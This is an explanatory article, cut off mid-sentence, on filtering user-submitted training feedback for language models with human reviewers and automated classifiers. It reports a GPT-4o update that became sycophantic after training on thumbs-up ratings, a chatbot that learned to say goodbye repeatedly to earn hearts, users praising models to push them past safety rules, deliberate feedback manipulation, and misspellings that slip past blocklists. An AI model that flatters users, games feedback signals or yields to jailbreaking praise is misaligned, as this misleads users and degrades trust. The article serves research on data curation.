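# Human reviewers and automated classifiers for filtering harmful or biased training feedback

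## What is training feedback, and what can be wrong with it?

Training feedback is material that people produce while using an AI model and that the developer then uses to train the model further. It includes ratings, corrections, comments and whole conversations. Most of it today concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers want it because it comes from people using the model for real tasks and costs little compared with hiring people to write or rank answers. But it comes from strangers, and some of it is abusive, false or one-sided. A few contributors deliberately try to make the model worse.

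Developers therefore filter feedback before training on it. They can have people read and judge the items, or have software score them and discard the bad ones. Which works better depends on scale, cost, accuracy and how each method treats the speech of particular cultures. Much of the research comes from social media moderation and the cleaning of web-scraped text, and its findings do not always apply to user feedback.

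A *feedback item* is one piece of user-submitted material that a developer considers for training, such as a rating, correction, comment or chat turn. A *reviewer* is a person who judges items, whether their job title is moderator, annotator or rater. A *filter* is software that keeps, removes or down-weights items without a person judging each one.

### Kinds of feedback and how they enter training

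The simplest training feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. The rating comes with a transcript of the conversation, so a filter has to check both. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if ChatGPT users who have opted out of training still rate an answer, the company can train on the entire conversation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar rule for business customers. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, it does not train on their chats by default, but it may train on any conversation they rate and stores it for up to five years.

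Written corrections carry more detail. For example, when a user fixes an email drafted by a writing assistant, the log holds both the original and the corrected version. The user isn't paid to make the correction but has a reason to do it well.

Feedback within a chat is less structured. A user might say "great job", rephrase the question, point out a mistake (with or without giving the right answer), or ask for something the reply left out. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these turns contained such feedback, and most of it was negative. It is also hard to detect automatically. When they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to find the feedback turns, it found 36% of them, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained no feedback.

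The last kind of feedback is contributed text, meaning the prompts and conversations themselves. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training directly on users' ordinary conversations and the comments in them, and reports clear gains over strong baselines. A large product generates too much of this text to use all of it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks, then thins out near-duplicates, then samples the rest to match set proportions.

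An item can enter training by three routes, and Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a written correction can take any of them. Here, *x* is the user's request, *y* is the model's answer and *y′* is the user's edited version.

- As an example to imitate: the developer adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to *y′* when it sees *x*.
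- As a preferred and a rejected answer: the developer trains the model to favour *y′* over *y* by more than the original model did. This requires only that the edit improved the draft, so it still works when the user gave up halfway and *y′* is mediocre.
- As a reward signal: the developer measures the distance between *y* and *y′*, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. An untouched draft costs nothing and a rewritten one costs a lot. A second model learns to predict this cost, and the main model then learns to write answers with a low predicted cost.

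Misra and colleagues prove that none of these is best for every user and every dataset. In tests with simulated users, a combination did better than any one alone.

A thumbs-up can be used in fewer ways, because it comes with neither a better answer to imitate nor a second answer to compare. It usually becomes a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of training. The company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers with several reward signals, and makes highly rated answers more likely. Thumbs-up feedback can also help select examples to imitate. Meta's character team trains a model to predict thumbs-up, uses the predictions to help rank candidate answers, and then trains on the top-ranked answers as examples.

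The way feedback enters training matters for filtering because it determines how a bad item affects the model. An abusive sentence used as an example teaches the model to write abusive sentences. A bad rating acts less directly, by slightly shifting a scoring model that then scores every answer the main model produces during training.

### Four faults

*Harmful text*, such as slurs, threats, or instructions for a crime, is the fault people usually have in mind. The harm is in the words, so a reviewer or filter can in principle find it by checking the item.

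A *wrong label on harmless text* is harder to spot. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports an extreme case. A very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) shopped in a simulated online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate program had approved after reading the simulated customer's reaction. Some customers thanked the model for trying and left with nothing. In three of five runs, the program wrongly approved one to three of these failures on the first night, and by the next day the model had largely stopped buying anything and its score had dropped to between 0 and 3 out of 100. In a second test, on customer service, the program read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it approved were failures that the customer had thanked the model for, because customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The users were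 simulated and the models tiny, so the size of the damage may not transfer to other systems, but any program that judges success from users' reactions should still miss failures that the users themselves can't see.

*Deliberate manipulation* covers items that someone submits to change the model. For example, when Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the public in 2022, it collected feedback from trolls along with everyone else's. The text may be harmless and each label plausible, but the submitter's intent is a problem, and often so is the repetition.

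A *skewed sample* can consist entirely of good items. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages get one, and the hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on hearts therefore learns what pleases people in those conversations. Nie and colleagues counter this kind of skew with quotas. No single AI character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is, and at least a tenth must be opening exchanges.

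Reading items one at a time is enough to find harmful text. Finding a wrong label also requires checking whether the answer deserved its rating. Manipulation shows up mainly in who sent what, and how often. Detecting a skewed sample requires looking at the whole collection. Most filtering tools that developers have borrowed from social media look for harmful text.

### Sincere praise that teaches something bad

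On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

According to OpenAI, the update added a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and it notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This could happen without anyone behaving badly, because people liked hearing that they were right and rated those answers well. A toxicity filter would have removed none of this feedback. The model also did well in offline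 tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

It is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of user feedback by varying only the weight it received. They trained a scoring model on a million conversations, a tenth of which users had marked with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the score no weight in the first, a little in the second and more in the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

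The version with the most weight on hearts earned 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them, but scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, against 0.72% for the other version, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to a user who had not finished. It learned this habit from the feedback. The hearts may all have been sincere, but people tend to leave one as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

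The same scoring model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data with a light safety classifier (a *classifier* is a trained model that scores an item for some category, here safety). This helped only marginally. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the low scores.

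Nie and colleagues found a problem similar to the goodbye problem in thumbs-up data. Users of Meta's AI characters tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and the team saw this as a repeat of OpenAI's sycophancy problem. Users also tend not to click when the model asks a clarifying question, but to click on the full answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to give long answers instead of asking useful questions. The team did not use thumbs-ups directly as a reward.

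Users can also praise answers that the model should not have given. Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of real chats: WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where visitors compare models. From each collection they took 1,000 user messages whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn complaints and 1,000 at random, and ran them through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. In both collections, the classifier rated the messages that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers then read examples and found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In the LMSYS chats, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue.

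This evidence is only suggestive. The toxicity difference is small, and the point about improper requests comes from reading examples without counting them. Refusals were also rare, at about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so most feedback has nothing to do with whether the model refused. Still, a developer who rewards whatever drew praise will reward some improper compliance, and there is no matching group of users who praise refusals to offset this error.

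Liu and colleagues also trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce more of what users had praised and less of what they had criticised. Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a test of hard questions from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat. Mistral-7B improved on an easier test.

### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can fail by removing an acceptable item (a *false removal*) or keeping a harmful one (a *miss*). *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the filter removes. *Precision* is the share of removed items that are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are harmful before filtering, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

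Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 feedback items, of which 2% are harmful. A filter removes 90% of the harmful items (its recall) and wrongly removes 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18,000 | 2,000 (misses) | 20,000 |
| Harmless | 49,000 (false removals) | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 items that the filter removes, 18,000 are harmful, which gives a precision of about 27%. Nearly three in four removals are mistakes. The cause is simply that harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more removals than a high success rate on the small one. With recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of harmless items wrongly removed,

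precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same filter has a precision of about 95% if *b* is 50%, as in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, but about 3.5% if *b* is 0.2%. Its precision on one body of text is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another unless the base rates of both are known.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it reduces the harmful share of the data from 2% to about 0.2% and removes one harmless item in twenty. A developer with plenty of feedback might accept that, though the effect of the removals on the model would have to be tested by experiment. The loss matters more when feedback is as scarce as Meta's hearts, or when the false removals fall mostly on one group of people, which can't be seen from the totals. Suppose 2% of the harmless items (19,600) are in a particular dialect, and the filter wrongly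 removes half of them (9,800). If it removes about 4.1% of the other harmless items, the overall false removal rate is still 5%.

### How curation differs from moderation

When a social media platform removes a post, the person who posted it usually notices. Virkkunen (2026), answering the European Parliament for the European Commission, said that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires clear explanations for removals and robust ways to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. According to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these reversals were out of 165 million decisions that users contested through the platforms' own channels, a success rate of about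 30%. People presumably contest the decisions they think they can win, so this is not the error rate of moderation as a whole. But a platform can learn from the complaints where its rules go wrong, without paying for the information.

Training curation has almost nothing like this. When a filter discards a user's correction, the user sees no change, because the chat is still there and the chatbot still answers. OpenAI's help page explains how to opt out of training but offers no notice or appeal to users whose contributions the company excludes. Anthropic would find it difficult even in principle to notify business customers, because it separates feedback from user and customer IDs before using it. This protects privacy but may leave the company unable to identify whom to notify.

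European law requires only aggregate disclosure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, including whether they trained on user interactions and details about the removal of illegal content. Contributors can learn from it whether the company used chats like theirs, but not what happened to their own. To find out what its filter wrongly removes, a developer has to have someone read a sample of the removed items.

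The two activities also differ in which mistakes matter. On a platform a single wrong removal silences someone, and a single miss can hurt whoever reads it. In a large training set one item barely registers, and scattered mistakes tend to cancel out. Nie and colleagues have a neat demonstration. Three annotators each judged the same pairs of answers, and the team trained one scoring model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a single annotator's verdict per pair, chosen at random, disagreements and all. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts the two models were right 70.9% and 71.0% of the time, against 66.8% for a model with no such training. The noise did no measurable harm. (The annotators were judging how engaging an answer was, and the team warns that factual questions may need stricter agreement.)

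Mistakes that all lean the same way do not cancel out. Messages containing "bye" were only twice as likely as average to earn a heart, but that was enough to make a chatbot say it almost four times as often. A filter that regularly mistakes one community's way of speaking for abuse would create a similar bias by removing that community's messages. Individual mistakes matter more when the training set is very small. Kongsilp's shopping model learned from so few examples that one to three bad ones could ruin it, so a developer who tunes a model to a single user or a rare language has to worry about individual items.

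## Can people review enough of it, and how reliable are they?

If three reviewers each spent one minute on every item in the million-item example, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 years for one person working 1,600 hours a year. At an assumed $20 an hour, it would cost $1 million. A large developer could pay that once, but a popular chatbot collects a million items quickly. Each version of the chatbot that Han and colleagues tested answered at least a million prompts.

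Faster judgements would reduce the total reviewing time. Platform moderators often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, as Spence and DeMarco (2025) note in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. At 20 seconds each, three judgements per item would take about 16,700 hours. But most people read only about 80 words in 20 seconds, which is enough to spot a slur but not to read a long conversation and work out whether the answer deserved its thumbs-down.

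Using one reviewer per item instead of three saves the same amount of time but reduces accuracy. The table below shows the results if every reviewer has the same error rates as the filter in the earlier example, the base rate stays at 2%, and reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Plan, at one minute a judgement | Hours | Harmful items removed | Harmless items removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
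| Three reviewers per item, majority decides | 50,000 | 19,440 | 7,105 | 73% |
| One reviewer per item | 16,667 | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| One reviewer, then two more on flagged items only, majority decides | 18,900 | 17,820 | 4,778 | 79% |
| Three reviewers on a random 10,000 items | 500 | 194 | 71 | 73% |

Two extra judgements on the flagged items prevent most of the false removals a single reviewer would make, for 13% more work. They don't catch harmful items the first reviewer missed, because nobody looks at those again. The random sample takes very little work and, if the labels are accurate, gives the base rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but it leaves 99% of the harmful items in the data.

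The table overstates how well a majority vote works because it assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and real reviewers don't. If all three misread a dialect as abusive, the vote won't correct the mistake.

### Written policies, training and agreement

Review starts with a *written policy* that tells reviewers what counts as harmful and what exactly they are judging. BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, labels a harmful question and its answer as safe if the answer is a refusal. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that many moderation datasets would label the same pair as harmful because of the question. The BeaverTails rule often makes more sense for training feedback, since a developer may want to keep good refusals to bad requests.

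Reviewers then practise. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a small project in which three students labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two rarer labels for mixed and unclear tweets. They first did two practice rounds on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements in between. Larger operations also slip in test items with known answers to catch people who click without reading.

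Turning several judgements into one label is called *aggregation*. The Setswana project kept the majority label and dropped tweets on which all three students differed. A developer can instead send split votes to a senior reviewer, who may also change the written policy if the same kind of item keeps dividing reviewers.

Managers track agreement between reviewers to see whether the policy is clear. The raw percentage is misleading when harm is rare, because two people who mark nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

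κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each marked as many items harmful as they actually did, but chose those items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 items and each flags 50 as harmful, with 25 items flagged by both. They agree on those 25 and on the 925 that neither flagged, so their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.95. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is therefore 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. The reviewers agree on 95% of all items but on only a third of the 75 that at least one of them flagged.

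Other versions of kappa give different numbers for the same judgements. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two reviewers. Randolph's kappa, which Abdulmumin and colleagues used, assumes that random reviewers would use every label equally often. With two labels, that makes *p*ₑ 0.5, and the example above scores 0.90 instead of 0.47. Some datasets come with only the raw percentage of agreement. According to *CourtGuard*, the BeaverTails reviewers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels. That would be a Cohen's kappa of about 0.63 if they marked half the items unsafe.

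Reviewers who share a blind spot or misread the policy in the same way will agree with each other, so a good kappa does not mean the labels are right.

### How often reviewers get it wrong

No large safety dataset has a complete set of labels known to be correct, so researchers estimate its errors indirectly. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built software to find wrong labels because checking by hand would have been too expensive. They ran it on 11 datasets drawn from public collections, including BeaverTails, the Civil Comments set of online comments, and conversations released by Anthropic. On average, the software found errors in 6.16% of the labels, and correcting them improved the models trained on the data. If that rate carried over to the million-item example, about 60,000 labels would be wrong, three times the number of harmful items.

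Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) report a higher figure in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They studied Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. They had eight scoring models, all near the top of a public ranking, choose between the same pairs of answers. For 7% of the pairs, no model's choice matched the human label, and for another 19% only one to three did. Disagreement was more common on harmlessness (39% of pairs) than on helpfulness (21%).

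The scoring models can be wrong too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs and explain their choices. Among the pairs where no model had agreed with the original label and the new reviewers also reversed it, 64% of the original labels were plain mistakes. In one pair, a user wanted ideas for a dog's Christmas present, and the original reviewer preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog over the one that suggested a bed and toys.

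Plain mistakes explain much less of the remaining disagreement. Often both answers were harmful or useless, but the original form gave reviewers no way to say so, so they had to pick one more or less at random. In other cases the new reviewers disagreed among themselves. Some preferred a direct answer and others a follow-up question, or they saw the same flaw and differed on how bad it was. By these numbers, plain mistakes in the group that no model agreed with make up at most about 4.5% of the dataset (64% of 7%). That is close to Zhu and colleagues' estimate, though it rests on a sample of only 40 pairs. Most of the "quarter unreliable" is bad pairs and differences of opinion. A "both are bad" button, which Yeh and colleagues recommend, would be a simple way to deal with the bad pairs.

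Later estimates vary just as widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the same Anthropic dataset are noisy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several LLMs label BeaverTails and found that any two of them disagreed on 10–20% of items. Because earlier work found that people disagree more than LLMs do, it infers that a different team of people might have assigned 3,000 to 6,000 of the labels differently. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has checked it by having new people relabel the dataset.

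Reviewers sometimes disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgements of a model's answers), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two datasets in which the same person had rated the same or very similar items more than once. In one, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's ratings were more than 30 points apart in 17% of pairs.

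The less consistent half of the reviewers rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so these errors were not random. That matters because random errors may do a model little harm, as Nie and colleagues' experiment with single annotators showed. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, which is serious if the verdict decides what a model trains on. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and neither demographics nor politics predicted it, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring.

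The comparison of differently worded prompts used only seven pairs, three of them equivalent in meaning. Consistent reviewers can also be wrong. Someone who rates everything as very harmful, for example, is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that dropping inconsistent reviewers produces a better model. Still, repeating a small share of items is cheap. If 50 of every 1,000 items a reviewer sees are repeats, the developer pays about 5% more and learns how far to trust that reviewer's labels.

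### Fatigue, pay and distress

The thirty-one person-years of reading would also be tedious, and quality may slip as the work goes on. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study with staff from a large technology company, reports signs of fatigue after an hour.

The Setswana project followed its three students for about ten weeks. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Working faster doesn't seem to explain the drop. The median time per label did fall, from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply at the fifth, after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets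 they didn't.

Working at the same time did predict agreement among the students. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets with more than a day between the first and last label. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that exams and deadlines spread out the later work. Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row, a sign that they weren't paying attention. It's hard to separate these causes with only three people, and students working side by side might have talked, although the software hid their labels from one another. They were also labelling sentiment rather than harm. Still, developers should probably calculate agreement batch by batch, because the project's overall kappa of 0.76 looked excellent despite the decline.

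Reviewing harmful material is distressing as well as tiring. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Of those surveyed, 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, 29% had low wellbeing, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material daily had more distress and secondary trauma (symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less often.

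A single survey without a comparison group can't prove that the work caused the distress. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. But earlier surveys also found the link between daily exposure and distress. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to the job, and Meta's settlement of a case over psychological injuries from graphic content.

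Many reviewers work for contractors in poorer countries. Meta long used a contractor called Sama for moderation in Kenya, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that Sama has a reputation as a sweatshop because of low pay and mistreatment. Her article also links to a report about contractors who said they were psychologically scarred by work for OpenAI that paid $2 an hour. At that wage, 50,000 hours of review cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, which helps explain why companies outsource it. The lowest cost estimates for human review therefore assume pay and conditions that a developer may not want to defend.

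Distress might affect reviewers' labels as well as the reviewers themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that reviewers under strain may start to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. If a whole team works under the same conditions, its members' preferences would shift in the same direction, and neither majority votes nor agreement statistics would reveal the shift. No measurements yet support this hypothesis. They also point out that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, and little from people who compare ordinary chatbot answers, which is presumably much less distressing than reading abusive chats.

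### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

With review this costly and unpleasant, companies have a strong reason to automate it, and in 2026 Meta did so on a very large scale. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would give more moderation to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors, such as Accenture, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names as one it had paid. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. By late June AI handled half of the review tasks, and Meta aimed for 90% by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. (The headline says staff, but the figure is for tasks.)

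Meta says the new LLM-based systems are better than people. According to a company statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, they make 13% fewer enforcement mistakes on average and find 10% more actual violations. In its March announcement, Meta reported much larger gains for sexual solicitation of adults, where the systems found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

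Some employees gave the *Guardian* a different account, which Harrison Dupré summarises. They said that the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that break no rules. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size and others had vanished, which made it harder for users to get wrong decisions reversed. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's similar complaint about harmless posts and too little oversight. It also reports that the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason is quality.

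Both accounts could be true. For example, human reviewers might make 100 mistakes, 90 in major languages and 10 in smaller ones. If AI cut the 90 to 72 but raised the 10 to 15, the total would fall by 13%, to 87. Users of the smaller languages would face 50% more mistakes, but the overall figure would still support Meta's claim.

Meta could settle this by publishing results for each language, but it has not. It also hasn't published the test items, their number, how it decided which decisions were mistakes, or how many mistakes people made before the change. A 13% cut in mistakes could mean going from 100 wrong decisions per thousand to 87, or from 10 to about 9. The employees have given examples and impressions but no counts, and those whose team has just lost half its staff are not neutral observers. Without better figures from either side, the dispute is not good evidence that AI review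 is better or worse than human review overall.

Meta trained the systems that are replacing its human reviewers partly on reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If reviewers leave, the company will have fewer recent human decisions for teaching the systems about new slang or scams.

TikTok has gone further with automation but offers even less evidence about accuracy. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated tools. In August 2025, TikTok had announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The 97% figure doesn't include an error rate, so a filter that removed videos at random could reach the same figure.

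Even complete figures from Meta would be only partly useful to a developer filtering feedback. Meta's systems look for posts that break platform rules, so the results are relevant to harmful text in feedback, but not to a wrong correction or an undeserved thumbs-up. Many of the posts are images and videos rather than text. Human moderators also often work in a hurry, and software that outperforms someone with 20 seconds per post may not outperform someone with two minutes and the whole conversation.

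A developer can run its own comparison with much less labor than a full review. If three reviewers each spend a minute on every item in a random sample of 20,000, the work takes 1,000 hours. If 2% of items are harmful, the sample contains about 400 harmful items, enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about three points, provided the reviewers' labels are right. The sample also contains about 400 items in a dialect that makes up 2% of the data, enough to show whether a filter wrongly removes half of the dialect's harmless items, as in the earlier example, provided the reviewers can read the dialect.

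## How do automated filters decide, and what do they get wrong?

Suppose a chatbot drafts a guide for forum moderators that calls "all immigrants are criminals" a strong political opinion. The user replies, "No, you idiot. 'All immigrants are criminals' is hate speech, not an opinion. Fix the guide." The reply insults the chatbot and repeats a hateful claim, but it also corrects a mistake the developer would probably want to know about. Whether the reply is kept as training feedback depends on which of four kinds of filter the developer uses.

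| Filter | Input | Output | Who can change its rules | Cost per item | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The text | Match or no match | Anyone who can edit the list | Almost nothing | Ignores context and misses odd spellings |
| Trained classifier | The text, sometimes with the conversation | A score for each kind of harm | A team that can relabel examples and retrain | Low, once the labels exist | Treats words common in harmful examples as harmful |
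| Quality filter | The text | A score for resemblance to chosen reference text | Whoever chooses the reference text | Low | Mistakes style for value |
| LLM judge | The text, the conversation and a written policy | A verdict, often with reasons | Anyone who can edit the policy | Highest of the four | Applies vague rules unpredictably and misses errors it could not fix |

### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases, and the filter removes any item that contains one of them. It removes the forum correction if "idiot" is on the list and keeps it if the list has only slurs, regardless of whether the correction is right.

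Changing a letter is often enough to get past a blocklist. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes training examples of threats spelled "k1ll" and "D3ath". A developer can add those spellings in seconds, but every new entry may also catch harmless text. An entry for "kill", for example, would also match programmers writing about how to kill a process. Blocklists are safest for strings with almost no innocent use, such as the address of a known scam site.

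### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples, then gives each new item a score between 0 and 1 for categories such as hate or self-harm. Its rules come from the labels and aren't written by hand, so a developer who changes the definition of harassment has to relabel examples and train the classifier again.

Labelling examples for OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier took a lot of work because harm was rare in the prompts users sent to OpenAI's models. Markov and colleagues, who built the classifier, found that only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A person labelling prompts at random would read about 6,000 to find one such threat.

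The team therefore used the current version of the classifier to help choose which prompts people labelled next. It scored a large random sample, and reviewers then labelled a mix of random prompts, prompts with high scores, and prompts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment, about 40% of the prompts chosen this way were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of prompts chosen at random.

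Some labels were still wrong. To find them, the team split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score the other half. They flagged examples whose scores contradicted their labels. Auditors checked a random sample of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, reviewers relabelled every flagged example.

A classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from correct labels. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them harmful, and the classifier came to rate the phrase by itself as hateful. That version might well have removed the forum correction. An early version also rated "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by adding 69,000 artificial examples. Some of these applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as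 a blanket, so that neither the insult nor the group's name would be enough to trigger a high score.

Markov and colleagues found that public data was a poor substitute for OpenAI's own in training a classifier to detect harmful content. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On self-harm, a classifier trained on public and artificial examples scored 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's traffic raised this to 0.621. A developer filtering feedback should expect a similar gap if its classifier was trained only on social media posts.

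LLMs now do much of the labelling. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing chat logs, trained on 60,361 records labelled by a panel of LLMs and 106,978 more scored by a larger classifier. The panel agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 88% of user requests and 83% of chatbot answers. LLM labelling is much cheaper than human labelling, but the classifier will tend to learn the panel's mistakes.

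### Setting the threshold

A score becomes a decision only when the developer picks a *threshold*, the score above which the filter removes an item. These scores are invented:

| Item | Score | Harmful? | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a named person | 0.97 | Yes | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The forum correction | 0.71 | No | Kept | Removed | Removed |
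| Slur with digits for letters | 0.62 | Yes | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Villain's speech from a user's novel | 0.55 | No | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Politely worded racist claim | 0.35 | Yes | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| "Wrong date, it was 1987" | 0.02 | No | Kept | Kept | Kept |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter has two misses and no false removals. At 0.6 it has one of each, and at 0.3 it has no misses but two false removals. No threshold gets everything right because the forum correction scores higher than the disguised slur, and fixing that would require a better classifier.

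Ovalle and colleagues measured the same trade-off on real scores. When they allowed Iris to flag 5% of harmless requests, it caught 78.6% of harmful ones. Allowing 10% raised that to 88.6%. Nearly half of their test requests were harmful, which is far more than a developer would usually see. If 2% of requests were harmful, about 24% of those flagged would be harmful at the 5% setting and about 15% at the 10% setting. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

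### Quality filters

A quality filter scores how closely a text resembles reference text the developer considers good. Developers use these filters mainly to clean web text for a model's initial training, and all the evidence here comes from that setting.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a very simple filter. It scores each document by the share of its five-character strings that also occur in a reference set of 2,221 Somali Wikipedia articles, then discards the 15% of documents with the lowest scores. This needs no examples of bad text, which is useful in a language with no labelled data. But the filter discarded 20.6% of the documents from Somali Wikipedia, compared with 5.8% of those from CC100, a collection of web text. The discarded articles were presumably short, since the reference set included only articles of at least 200 words, and every string in those articles would count as a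 match.

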